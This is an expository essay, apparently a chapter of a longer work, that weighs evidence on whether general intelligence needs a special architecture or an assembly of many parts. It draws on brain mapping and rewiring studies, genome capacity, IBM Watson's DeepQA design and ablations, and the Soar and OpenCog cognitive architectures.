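Brain scans provide more direct evidence of how many distinct regions there are. In *A multi-modal parcellation of human cerebral cortex*, Glasser, Coalson and colleagues (2016) mapped the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, in 210 healthy young adults. They measured its thickness, its myelin content (myelin is the fatty insulation around nerve fibres), its activity during seven tasks, and which places became active together at rest. They also used orderly layouts within areas, such as the map of the visual field. An algorithm marked places where these properties changed abruptly. Nearly all borders needed sharp changes in at least two independent measures, at roughly matching positions in both hemispheres. Two neuroanatomists then interpreted the candidates and discarded those that looked like artefacts.

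The result was 180 areas in each hemisphere, 83 of which earlier researchers had described. One of these 180, area 55b, has less myelin than its neighbours above and below, has different connections, and becomes strongly active when people listen to stories. In a second group of 210 people, 96% of the borders again showed large differences in at least two kinds of measurement. Glasser and colleagues consider 180 a likely minimum, because some of their areas probably contain several smaller ones. Previous estimates ranged from about 50 to 200.

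The count of 360 areas across both hemispheres does not establish that the brain has hundreds of specialised parts, because most areas have a counterpart with a similar role in the other hemisphere. A border between two areas proves that their tissue differs, but not that either could work without the other. The people scanned were adults, so the map also can't be used to separate each area's evolved properties from its learned ones.

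### Similar tissue and rewired ferrets

Under a microscope, the areas look alike. Most of the cortex has about six layers, with similar types of cell connected in similar ways. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that every area carries out the same basic operation, and that one area handles vision and another hearing because their inputs and outputs differ. But the areas are not identical. Cells are unusually densely packed in primary visual cortex, and Glasser and colleagues could use thickness and myelin to find borders because both vary across the cortex. Similar tissue could also carry out different operations, just as two chips of the same design can run different programs.

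Mriganka Sur and colleagues tested Mountcastle's idea by routing signals from the eyes to auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. In newborn ferrets, they removed the brain regions where nerve fibres from the eyes usually end, and cut off signals from the ears to the auditory thalamus, which relays them to auditory cortex. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed visual signals on to auditory cortex. In 1988 Sur's team reported that cells in auditory cortex responded to light, and that some responded most strongly to lines at particular angles or movement in particular directions, as cells in visual cortex do. By 2000, they had also found that the rewired cortex developed a map of line angles, though a less orderly one than in normal visual cortex.

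Another experiment from 2000 tested whether the animals could use these signals. Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur rewired one side of ferrets' brains and trained the animals to go to one spout when they saw a light and another when they heard a sound. During training, the lights appeared only where the normal hemisphere processed them. When the researchers later showed lights to the rewired hemisphere, the ferrets mostly went to the spout for light. After the researchers removed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets behaved as if blind to lights shown to that hemisphere.

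These results are strong evidence that input shapes what an area does. They are weaker evidence for a single algorithm throughout the cortex, since vision and hearing are both senses and the rewired ferrets saw less sharply than normal ones. Genes also partly set the layout of the areas before any experience. At birth, mice without the gene Emx2 already have smaller areas than normal at the back of the cortex, including the visual area, and larger ones at the front.

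Reading shows how much learning can add to this early layout. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so evolution can't have prepared a region for it. Yet Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen have described a patch of the left hemisphere that responds strongly to written words, in nearly the same place in readers of very different scripts. Damage to it can destroy the ability to read while leaving speech intact. This selective loss, along with the patch's speed and automatic operation, meets several of Fodor's criteria, but the patch becomes specialised for words through learning. A specialised region, or an injury that removes one particular ability, is therefore poor evidence that the specialisation is innate.

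### Regions with several jobs

Many regions also contribute to more than one ability. A region that researchers once considered dedicated to faces also becomes active when people look at cars and birds. Broca's area, known for its role in speech, takes part in recognising actions and imagining movement. Both examples appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which draws on work by the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson and others. In *Neural Reuse* (2010), Anderson compared 1,469 imaging experiments in eleven domains, such as vision, language and reasoning. A typical region was active in nine of the domains.

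Anderson concluded that each brain region does much the same low-level work in every task, and that tasks differ in which regions work together. This partly supports both sides of the debate about AGI. If newer abilities such as language reuse older circuits in new combinations, the arrangement of those circuits matters a lot, as the architecture claim predicts. The circuits also had earlier, narrower uses, which is the closest the brain comes to the assembly claim. But they never existed as separate products, since evolution modified them inside animals that had to keep functioning throughout.

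Averaging over many brains may exaggerate how much the same areas are reused for different tasks, because the positions of areas differ between people. In 2012, Evelina Fedorenko, John Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher examined individuals and found parts of Broca's area that responded selectively to language directly beside parts that responded to many kinds of difficult task.

The unselective parts belong to what Duncan calls the multiple-demand network, a set of regions mainly in the frontal and parietal lobes. It becomes more active as a task gets harder, whether the task involves words, numbers or shapes. *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* used scans of 449 people to locate the network on the map of 180 areas. The network's core covers ten of these areas in each hemisphere. In a study of 80 patients with brain damage, injury to this network predicted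 a loss of ability to solve unfamiliar problems, while injury of the same size elsewhere did not. Duncan suggests that the network divides a task into steps and assembles what each step needs.

Fodor expected unencapsulated reasoning to have no particular location in the brain, so the existence of this network counts against part of his view. It also complicates the assembly claim, because the network is a distinct part but is useful for almost everything, and no collection of narrow programs would include a part like that.

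### What fits in the genome

The human genome limits how much of the brain's specialisation can be innate. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each pair carries at most 2 bits because it is one of four possible letters. The genome therefore holds at most about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

An adult brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections between them. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list of where every connection goes would need some 450 terabytes, nearly 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. Most connections are short, so the list could be compressed, but not by anything close to that factor. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain, and experience has to determine most of the details. The genome's capacity doesn't limit how much the brain can store from experience. Even if each connection stored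 only one bit, the adult brain would hold 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times as much as the genome.

A genome of 775 megabytes has a lot of room for programs, although people often use this calculation to argue that intelligence must be simple. Three hundred innate modules could have about 2.6 megabytes each. Even if only a tenth of the genome is useful, each could have about 260 kilobytes, enough for a substantial piece of software. The true figure is smaller, because the same genome also has to build the liver and the immune system. This limit is compatible with a few hundred compact mechanisms for older tasks, but it rules out encyclopaedic innate knowledge and makes a separate innate mechanism for every human skill very unlikely.

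### A simple learner and a steering system

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025), a physicist turned AI safety researcher, uses these facts to argue against the assembly claim. He describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings, with a similar unit repeated about 100 million times. He adds that the whole design has to fit in the genome and that little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets with this one design, unmodified. People operating a new kind of remote-controlled robot improve within hours, and nobody has to develop a new brain for the task. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that AI researchers have not yet discovered, and he expects a future AI built on it to acquire new skills in the same way.

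According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns during the animal's lifetime, and a steering subsystem. He assigns more than 90% of the brain to the learning subsystem. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supply innate drives and reactions, such as hunger and pain, and so influence what the animal comes to care about. Even on Byrnes's account, the brain may contain many purpose-built parts, but they guide learning and don't solve problems in chemistry or law.

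The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone suspects that much of the complexity is in this guidance. In *Adam Marblestone*, an interview with Patel, he suggests that evolution may have given different brain areas many different loss functions (the measures of error that a learner tries to reduce), and that these switch on at different stages of development. An engineer who copied only the learning algorithm might then get a system that could learn almost anything but picked up very little that was useful. Marblestone says nobody knows whether the cortex has one universal algorithm.

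Readers of *Foom & Doom 1* challenged its inference from the brain to a simple core of intelligence. One found it incoherent to cite brains as evidence for something simpler than a language model, since brains are messier than language models. Another questioned whether farming was so remote from evolved skills, since hunter-gatherers already encouraged useful plants and burned land to attract game. The genome's size limits how much information the brain's innate design can contain, but this only partly helps Byrnes answer the first objection, because a design can fit in 775 megabytes and still be very complicated.

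A third reader argued that evolution searches by small local steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many innovations, each useful when it arose, though he conceded that one of them could account for most of the value. Byrnes replied that several parts of the brain are essential, and that a copy might do nothing impressive until all of them were in place. He thinks the cortex is the secret ingredient and that AI researchers already know about the other useful components, such as learning from rewards. But if several parts must be present before any of them is visibly useful, researchers can't tell when they have one part right, as with Simon's safe without the clicks, and even a simple design could take a long time to find.

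### Humans and chimpanzees

Human and chimpanzee lineages separated roughly six or seven million years ago, and the two species' abilities now differ enormously. If the main cause was a change in the brain's architecture, that would support Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's.

The most obvious difference between human and chimpanzee brains is size, with the human brain having about three times the volume. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, so she describes it as a scaled-up primate brain. This finding fits the scaling view of AI well.

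Human brains are also arranged differently from chimpanzee brains. Chad Donahue and colleagues (2018) found that prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up a share of the cortex up to 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. James Rilling and colleagues (2008) found that a bundle of fibres linking frontal regions with language regions in the temporal lobe is much larger in humans and extends further into the temporal lobe. A new or stronger connection between existing regions is a change of architecture even in the strict sense. But evolution altered size, proportions and connections together, along with the length of childhood, so comparing the two species can't isolate the effect of architecture as a clean swap test would.

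Culture also complicates the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years and have farmed for only about the last 12,000, with much the same brains throughout. Much of the visible gap between the species is therefore knowledge that people have accumulated and taught one another. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The two groups performed about equally well on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but the children did much better on social tasks, such as copying a demonstrated solution. The team concluded that humans have specialised skills for learning from others. If so, the decisive difference may have been a fairly narrow ability whose benefits grew as knowledge accumulated over generations.

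## IBM Watson: a hundred narrow techniques in one system

Watson, a question-answering computer that IBM built for the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, matches the assembly claim more closely than the brain does. The brain's parts evolved together, so nobody had to join ready-made ones. Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the quiz's two leading champions, in a contest recorded in January 2011 and broadcast that February. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, describes the match as the result of almost four years of work.

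Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, count more than 100 techniques for analysing language, finding possible answers and weighing evidence. They say the way they combined these techniques was "far more important" than any particular one. This seems to endorse both claims, although it comes from Watson's builders and predates the *Jeopardy!* match. Measurements in later IBM papers allow a partial check.

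In *Jeopardy!*, a player who buzzes in wins a clue's money value for a correct answer and loses it for a wrong one. The clues cover almost any subject. In a sample of 20,000 clues, IBM's team found 2,500 different words for the type of answer wanted, such as "country" or "maneuver", and the 200 most common accounted for less than half of the clues. Building a module for each subject would have been impractical, so most of Watson's parts specialise in a kind of work, such as comparing dates or matching grammar. A single clue may need dozens of them.

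Watson used existing search engines, dictionaries and databases, and one of its techniques for comparing sentences came from an algorithm for comparing biological molecules. But IBM's team made a large share of the specialised parts for Watson itself. *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013) reports that the team wrote over 500,000 lines of code, in more than 130 component projects.

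### One clue through the system

DeepQA, Watson's architecture, is easiest to understand by following a clue through it. One of the team's examples is "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", whose answer is Nixon.

Watson first runs several programs that parse the question, look for names and dates, and identify the focus, the word that the answer would replace. Here the focus is "he", and the grammar shows that "he" received the pardon.

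Next, Watson searches its stored encyclopedias, news articles and databases in several ways at once, since the contest rules barred it from using the web. It extracts several hundred candidate answers from the results. Many of these can be wrong, but the right answer needs to be among them, because no later stage can recover an answer that the search missed. The team settled for having the right answer among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues. Quick checks then cut the list to about 100.

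For each remaining candidate, Watson searches again with the candidate's name added to the query. For Nixon, this finds the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 scorers then assess the evidence in different ways. One counts the words that the sentence shares with the clue, giving more weight to rare words. Another looks for long matching sequences, such as the date. These two scorers give Ford and Nixon nearly the same score because the sentence contains both names. A third compares the grammar of the sentence with that of the clue and finds that Nixon received the pardon, so it gives Ford a lower score.

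Finally, Watson merges different names for the same answer, such as "J.F.K." and "John F. Kennedy", and combines the scores into a confidence. Gondek, Lally and colleagues describe the method, logistic regression, in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*. The program multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a total z, and converts z to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The table applies this method to the pardon clue with invented scores and weights, and a constant of −4.

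| | Weight | Nixon | Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared words** | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Matching sequence** | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Matching grammar** | 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Weighted sum** | | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| **z (sum − 4)** | | 1.1 | −2.1 |
| **Confidence** | | 75% | 11% |

If the clue is worth $1,000, answering "Nixon" at 75% confidence gains $500 on average, so Watson should press the buzzer. The constant is negative because correct candidates are rare. A candidate with no supporting evidence would get a confidence of about 2%.

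Watson learned the weights for its scores from about 25,000 old clues with known answers, rather than having them set by hand. Those clues produced 5.7 million pairs of a clue and a candidate answer, each with 550 scores. Watson also learned separate weights for some types of clue, such as puzzles, and ranked the candidates in seven phases, one of which reconsidered only the best five.

This design avoids much of the difficulty of combining many parts. Fifty scorers form 1,225 pairs, but the scorers mostly don't need to communicate with one another. Each sends its numbers to the merging program, which learns how much weight to give them. The numbers can measure different things, so one scorer can send a probability and another a count. When someone changes a scorer, the team retrains the weights instead of adjusting the other scorers. *Making Watson fast* (Epstein, Schor and colleagues, 2012)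 describes the common packaging and data structures that let the parts run together.

Independence also made Watson fast enough to play. An early version took two hours per clue on a single processor. Different machines could examine different candidate answers at the same time, so using 2,500 processor cores cut this to three to five seconds.

### From 13% to 71%

IBM already had a question-answering system, PIQUANT, which four people had developed over six years. It ranked among the top three to five systems in TREC, a series of public evaluations whose questions were much simpler than *Jeopardy!* clues. After four weeks of adaptation, it answered 13% of 500 sample clues correctly. Even on the 5% of clues where it was most confident, it was right only 47% of the time.

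Since a player can stay silent, the team also measured precision, the share of attempted clues that the system got right. By the end of 2008, DeepQA had a precision of about 70% when it attempted the 70% of clues with its highest confidence scores. By 2010 the figure was about 85%. If all clues were worth the same, the net score per 100 clues would rise from 28 (49 right, 21 wrong) to 49 (59.5 right, 10.5 wrong). Past human winners typically answered 40–50% of the clues in a game, with a precision of 85–95%. Jennings answered an average of 62% of clues with 92% precision during his run of 74 wins. The human figures are only roughly comparable with DeepQA's because human players also had to beat their opponents to the buzzer. When the final system had to answer every clue in a new test set, it got 71.1% right.

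The timing of these gains fits poorly with the architecture claim. *AdaptWatson* (Ferrucci and Brown, 2012) reports that the team had a first version of the DeepQA framework by the end of 2007 and that it performed poorly. After some early jumps, progress was steady and incremental as the researchers improved the parts and added new ones. Hanson, who has cited Watson in support of his view, expects complex systems to improve this way.

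DeepQA's architecture may have made the incremental progress possible. A researcher could add a scorer, retrain the weights and soon learn whether the whole system had improved, much as the safecracker in Simon's example hears a click when one dial is set correctly. By 2010 the team had run more than 5,500 experiments averaging about 2,000 processor-hours each, which would have taken one processor over 1,200 years.

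### What the ablations measured

Brown and colleagues tested the final version of Watson on 3,508 clues that its developers had never seen. Removing all 50 evidence scorers lowered accuracy from 71.1% to 50.0%. Removing a single scorer never lowered it by as much as one percentage point, and the loss was rarely statistically significant.

Small effects were partly inevitable. If the 21.1 points were divided equally among 50 scorers, each would contribute about 0.4 points, and tests of this size could reliably detect only differences of about half a point. Experiments on a stripped-down Watson with just one evidence scorer give stronger evidence of overlap. Adding a single component often improved that system by 2 to 5 points, much more than the full system lost when the same component was removed.

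The 16 scorers that checked whether a candidate answer was the right type of thing show the same pattern. Together they added nearly 5 points, but the best of them added about 3 on its own. When a system has many scorers, the others would often have supplied what a specialized one contributes. Watson's scorers therefore added less together than the sum of what each could add alone, unlike the new parts and new architecture in the hypothetical swap test, which added more together than separately.

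The stages don't overlap in this way, because a scorer can't make up for a search that never found the right answer. A part with a small average effect can still be useful. A scorer that used geographical knowledge added 1.9 points on the questions it applied to, but much less on a random sample of clues. In another example from the team, a simple search ranked Bolivia above Argentina as the country that shares Chile's longest border, because news reports often covered a dispute between Chile and Bolivia. Evidence from geography and from better-matched passages moved Argentina to the top.

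The merging program mattered more than any single scorer. Gondek and colleagues compared the full program with a basic version that used the same scores but only a single round of logistic regression. The full program raised accuracy by 4.5 points, and raised precision by 5.9 points when Watson answered only the 70% of questions it was most confident about. More than half of the gain in accuracy came from handling missing scores better, such as when a scorer that compares dates is given a clue that contains no date.

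Ferrucci and colleagues were therefore right that combining the techniques mattered more than any particular technique. But with a hundred techniques, any one of them is likely to contribute little. As a group, the evidence scorers contributed more than four times as much as the improvements to merging. The 4.5-point gain from those improvements understates the value of merging, since even the basic version learned its weights from thousands of clues. The published ablations therefore don't establish that the architecture mattered more than the parts taken together.

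### Two incomplete swap tests

Before it designed DeepQA, the team ran something close to a swap test by adding new components to its old architecture. For many months, researchers programmed algorithms from the published literature and added them to the standard pipeline, which analysed the question, searched, and then selected an answer. The additions had no significant effect on *Jeopardy!* clues or even on TREC questions.

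The researchers then changed nearly everything, including the architecture, their measures of success, their engineering practices and the way they worked together, even moving from private offices into one room, so the later gains can't all be due to the architecture. The published algorithms had also been hard to reproduce outside their original systems, so the early attempt may have failed partly because the researchers couldn't get the parts working.

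In a second experiment, in 2008, IBM and Carnegie Mellon University added components from two older systems, PIQUANT and the university's OpenEphyra, to the new DeepQA architecture. These components identified answer types and generated candidate answers. The researchers used them alongside DeepQA's existing components and retrained the final ranking on TREC questions.

| System | Accuracy on TREC questions |
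|---|---|
| **PIQUANT or OpenEphyra, complete** | below 50% |
| **DeepQA with its *Jeopardy!* parts** | about 35% |
| **DeepQA with its *Jeopardy!* parts, selected parts from both older systems, and retrained ranking** | above 60% |

After only a few weeks of work, the combined system beat both older systems on the task they were designed for. This is the best evidence in Watson's history that an architecture can make good use of parts from elsewhere. It is limited evidence, because the combined system also had DeepQA's own searchers and scorers, and nobody published a test of DeepQA with only the older parts. Without that result, we can't separate the effects of the architecture, DeepQA's own parts and the retraining.

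For a thesis at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, Gallagher built a separate system in the style of DeepQA. Its first answer to *Jeopardy!* questions was correct 41% of the time, compared with 71.1% for Watson. The comparison is loose because the two systems used different questions, texts and computers as well as different components. Still, the result suggests that knowing DeepQA's design was not enough to reproduce Watson's performance.

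### From quiz clues to cancer

IBM wanted DeepQA to be useful far beyond television, most prominently in medicine. Ferrucci, Levas and colleagues (2013), in *Watson*, set out a plan for a system that would help doctors make decisions by finding and weighing evidence. DeepQA's general framework of proposing answers, gathering evidence and learning how to combine scores carried over, as did the methods for testing new components. The strategies for choosing clues and placing bets had no medical use.

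Much of the rest needed new work. Ferrucci and Brown explain that adapting Watson to a new field requires suitable texts, enough questions with known answers to retrain the models, and experts to check the results. Researchers also have to invent algorithms for problems the existing parts can't solve. This research was the most expensive step, and they hoped less of it would be needed as the stock of algorithms grew.

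The purpose of Watson's output also changed in medicine, where a doctor may want several possibilities, each with evidence to check, rather than the single answer a quiz requires. IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Watson Goes to Med School* quotes a project member as saying that the medical training was "nothing close to a plug and play". At that stage, IBM was aiming only for expertise in a few types of cancer.

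Watson fell far short of IBM's commercial ambitions. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent more than $62 million on a Watson-based system to advise cancer doctors, and put the project on hold in 2016 without having used the system to treat patients. The University of Texas auditors who reported the spending examined contracts and payments, and stated that they were not judging the technology. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics business of its Watson Health division to Francisco Partners, an investment firm, which renamed it Merative. Neither event is a reliable test of DeepQA, because IBM had put the Watson name on many different products, and much of what it sold came from health-data companies it had bought.

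The adaptation work is more informative than the sale because it shows the difference between a general architecture and a general system. Engineers can use a general architecture to build systems for many tasks, whereas a general system can do many tasks without engineers rebuilding it for each one. DeepQA was a fairly general architecture within question answering, as the TREC experiment showed. Watson was a narrow system, and the contest excluded clues with pictures or sound. When Watson needed a new ability, people had to notice this, write a component and supply training data. If intelligence is the capacity to acquire skills, as Voss defines it, much of the intelligence in this process belonged to the researchers.

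### Question answering after Watson

Later systems needed far fewer hand-built parts. In 2017, Danqi Chen and colleagues presented DrQA, which used Wikipedia to answer questions and had two main components. One searched for relevant articles, and the other, a neural network, read them and located the answer in the text. In 2020, Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer using passages found by a search. They trained the part that encodes the question for the search together with the part that writes the answer, so the two could adapt to each other. Many current AI products also let a language model search the web before answering, although the model can answer many quiz clues without searching.

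Watson needed one piece of code, a grammar scorer, to work out who received the pardon in "Ford pardoned Nixon", another to recognise that "J.F.K." and "John F. Kennedy" are the same person, and a third to work out that someone born in 1817 could not have taken a job in 1594. A language model learns to interpret sentences like "Ford pardoned Nixon" in training, and the same network can usually make the other two judgements as well.

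Search has remained a separate part because it lets a company update a collection of documents without retraining a network, and lets a reader check an answer against its source. But PIQUANT had already separated finding documents from extracting an answer. DeepQA's distinctive addition was a large set of separate scorers with learned weights, and a single trained network now does most of what they did.

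IBM's choice of specialised scorers was reasonable in 2007, when no available network could read well enough to replace them. They were the best available way to judge evidence for a few years, and then a more general part made most of them unnecessary. This counts against treating a successful assembly as an early version of a general system.

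## Soar and OpenCog: architectures designed for general intelligence

A cognitive architecture is a fixed design of memories, processes and control for all of a mind's abilities. Its designers settle the arrangement before they know which tasks the system will face, whereas IBM built Watson for one quiz show and then tried to extend it.

Soar and OpenCog are long-running projects that try to reach general intelligence through the design of an architecture, but they began from opposite ideas about its parts. Soar's designers started with very few mechanisms and expected every ability to come from applying them repeatedly to different knowledge. OpenCog's designers doubt that any one method is enough, so they combine several quite different methods of reasoning and learning. Of the two, only OpenCog looks like an assembly of many components.

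### How Soar makes a decision

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, created the first version of Soar in 1982 with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, according to *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019). Soar stores most of its knowledge about how to act as if-then rules. Its working memory holds a description of the current situation and the goal. An operator is a step that would change the situation.

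*Score* (2023) divides Soar's repeated cycle into five phases. In the input phase, Soar takes in new information. In the elaboration phase, rules whose conditions hold add conclusions to working memory and propose operators, until no more rules can fire. In the last three phases, Soar chooses one operator, applies it and outputs any commands to the outside world.

*NL2GenSym* (2025) illustrates the cycle with a water-jug puzzle. In one version, Soar has a five-gallon jug and a three-gallon jug, both empty, and must end up with exactly one gallon in the smaller jug. It can fill a jug from a tap, empty a jug, or pour one jug into the other until the first is empty or the second is full. At the start, emptying and pouring would do nothing, so the rules suggest two operators, filling the large jug and filling the small one.

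If Soar has no knowledge that favours either operator, it reaches an impasse. It then creates a substate, a new structure in working memory that records the reason for the impasse and links to the original problem. The same cycle runs inside the substate to choose between the two operators. If Soar has rules for simulating moves, it can try both. Filling the small jug leads to a solution in four moves: fill the small jug, pour it into the large one, fill the small jug again, and pour from it until the large one is full. The last pour leaves one gallon in the small jug, because the large jug has room for only two more. Any solution that starts with the large jug takes at least six moves. Soar therefore records a preference for filling the small jug, removes the substate and continues.

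Soar then saves the result through a process called chunking. It traces which facts the reasoning in the substate depended on and makes them the conditions of a new rule. Here the rule would be roughly "if the jugs hold five and three gallons, both are empty, and the goal is one gallon in the smaller jug, prefer to fill the smaller jug." The next time these conditions hold, the rule fires immediately and no impasse occurs. But the rule is only as general as the reasoning that produced it. Because the simulation used the sizes of the jugs, the rule would not help with jugs of seven and four gallons.

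Soar handles other gaps in its knowledge the same way. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) explains that an impasse also occurs when no rule suggests an operator, or when Soar has chosen an operator but lacks the knowledge to carry it out. A kitchen robot that has chosen "make tea" but lacks the knowledge to do it could use the substate to work out smaller steps, such as boiling water. Laird holds that complex thought comes from sequences of these simple cycles, with no additional modules for planning, language or reflection on one's own thinking. If he is right, premise 2 of the argument for the combined view is false on its strong reading, because many abilities share one mechanism.

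For more than twenty years, Soar had one long-term memory, for rules, and one way of learning, called chunking. The current generation, Soar 9, also has memories for facts and past episodes, and it can learn from rewards. Its designers wanted few parts but had to add some, though the total is still closer to a dozen than to hundreds.

### ACT-R and the Common Model of Cognition

ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, resembles Soar, but researchers use it mostly to model human behaviour, including how long people take and what they forget. ACT-R's working memory is a fixed set of small buffers, and only one rule fires in each cycle. It retrieves facts more easily if it has used them recently and often. Soar has no limit on its working memory, which makes complex agents easier to build but Soar a less realistic model of human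 short-term memory.

In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom described what such designs share in a "standard model of the mind", now called the Common Model of Cognition. It has five modules: perception, action, working memory, a procedural memory for skills, and a declarative memory for facts and experiences. The modules run independently and communicate through working memory, apart from one direct link between perception and action. Learning changes the contents of the memories, but not the modules or the connections between them.

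In 2021 Andrea Stocco and colleagues, including the three researchers who proposed the Common Model, compared it with brain scans of 200 people doing seven kinds of task. They matched each module to a brain region and tested how well the model's connections predicted the influence of one region on another. The model fitted the data better than six alternative layouts. This supports it as a rough account of how information moves around the brain, but it is much weaker evidence that a machine with the same five modules would be intelligent, because the machine's memories would also need the right contents.

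Soar and ACT-R have nearly all the same modules, but Laird reports that a straightforward conversion of programs from one to the other is impossible. For example, an ACT-R program often has to store intermediate results in long-term memory, while a Soar program keeps them in working memory. Researchers therefore can't easily transfer the knowledge that makes one architecture useful to the other, as they would need to for a swap test that runs the same knowledge in both and compares the results.

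### OpenCog's shared store

Goertzel's path to OpenCog began with Webmind, a late-1990s project to run pattern-recognising agents across the internet. Its successor, Novamente, put all knowledge in one store and ran different cognitive processes over it (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023, *OpenCog Hyperon*). In 2008 the developers released much of Novamente's code as OpenCog. CogPrime, which Goertzel later renamed PrimeAGI, is his design for a mind that runs on this software.

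The store, called the AtomSpace, is a network of nodes and links. Unlike a link in an ordinary network, which joins two nodes, an AtomSpace link can join several nodes and can also point to another link. The system can therefore store "Bob is nice" as one link and "Alice doubts that Bob is nice" as a second link that points to the first. Any process can search the store using a pattern with blanks. If the store contains "Sam is a frog", "Tom is a cat" and "Sophia is a robot", the pattern "x is a robot" finds Sophia.

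Goertzel (2017), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, describes the main processes that work on this store.

| Process | What it does |
|---|---|
| **Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN)** | Draws conclusions from uncertain statements |
| **MOSES** | Evolves small programs by varying them and keeping the best |
| **Pattern mining** | Finds informative patterns in the store and extends them |
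| **Attention allocation (ECAN)** | Gives each item an importance score, which spreads along links and guides the other processes |
| **Clustering and concept blending** | Form new concepts from existing ones |

With a shared store, each process needs only one interface instead of a separate one for every other process. Watson's merging program saved its builders work in a similar way. But Watson's scorers mostly worked independently, while Goertzel wants each process to be able to take over another's unfinished work.

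### Cognitive synergy

Goertzel calls this mutual help "cognitive synergy" and proposes it as a way to deal with the rapid growth of possibilities in any large search. If a logic program can make 20 different inferences at each step, it has 3.2 million possible chains of five steps, and a different method might find a shortcut.

Goertzel formally defines a process as stuck when it can find no reliable way to make progress towards the system's goals. For each pattern the process might produce, he multiplies four numbers: how much the pattern would serve the goals, the confidence in that estimate, the chance that the process can produce the pattern, and the confidence in that chance. The highest product is the process's confidence, and its stuckness is 1 minus that confidence. Suppose the best option for PLN gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.07, so its stuckness is about 0.93. If MOSES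 has a 0.8 chance of producing its pattern and the other numbers are the same, its confidence is about 0.58 and its stuckness is about 0.42.

Two processes have synergy, under this definition, if there are many situations in which exactly one of them is stuck. This condition is too weak on its own. A chess engine and a spam filter would meet it, since each is stuck on the other's task, but neither can help the other. Goertzel's further conjectures add that each process must be able to translate the other's intermediate results into its own terms with little computation. If translating a problem takes 5 units of computation, solving it takes 20 and translating the answer back takes 5, getting help takes 30 units in total, which is worthwhile if the first process would have needed 200 alone.

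In one of Goertzel's examples, the system has stored the fact that Bob is nice and must infer whether he is helpful. The process might go as follows, with some details invented. ECAN raises the importance of everything linked to Bob. PLN looks for a chain of inferences from "nice" to "helpful", finds only weak ones and gets stuck. The pattern miner finds that nice people in the store often lend tools and answer questions. MOSES evolves this pattern into a short program that predicts who is helpful. The system translates the program into a logical statement that people who lend tools and answer questions are helpful 80% of the time. PLN can then draw a conclusion about Bob, who does both, and the new link changes the importance values that ECAN assigns.

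Translation is the difficult step. For this step, Goertzel relies on the Curry–Howard correspondence, a result in logic that matches programs with proofs. The correspondence shows that such translations can exist, but it doesn't guarantee that they will take little computation or that the result will help the process that got stuck.

### Parts adapted to one another

In his essay for IIIM, Goertzel argues that earlier integrations failed because separate research communities had developed the parts from different theories and tuned them for different tasks and environments. The brain's parts are diverse too, but evolution adapted them to work together, as it did the body's organs. He conjectures that a machine whose parts fit together this closely, in a suitable environment, could reach the intelligence of a child.

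This explanation is in tension with the assembly claim, because programs built separately for narrow purposes have not been adapted in this way. Yet Goertzel and Pitt (2012) say in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* that OpenCog's learning modules also work as narrow AI and that developers built some of them largely for that use. The two positions are compatible if engineers can adapt a narrow program later. How far OpenCog supports the assembly claim then depends on how much of each program remains after the adaptation, which nobody has measured.

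### What the projects have built

Soar's best-known application is TacAir-Soar, a program that used more than 5,000 rules to fly simulated military aircraft. During a 48-hour training exercise in 1997, it flew all the American fixed-wing aircraft, and it could accept new orders in flight and coordinate with people. Laird's group later built Rosie, a Soar agent that has learned dozens of games and puzzles from instructions in simple English. Both programs used the same architecture, but developers had to supply different knowledge for each. Like DeepQA, Soar is more clearly a general architecture than a general system. Its builders have mainly used programs like these to demonstrate its abilities, and Soar has no well-known score on a broad test of general ability.

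OpenCog has a more limited track record than Soar. Goertzel and colleagues say that Novamente had limited practical uses, especially in processing language and signals. In 2012 OpenCog's developers were using it to control characters in virtual worlds. Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov later connected it to Torch, a software library for neural networks, but the combination was inefficient because OpenCog ran much more slowly than the networks. Goertzel wrote in 2017 that nobody had systematically studied how much clustering and concept blending help each other, and he described his own arguments for synergy in the design as somewhat "hand-wavy".

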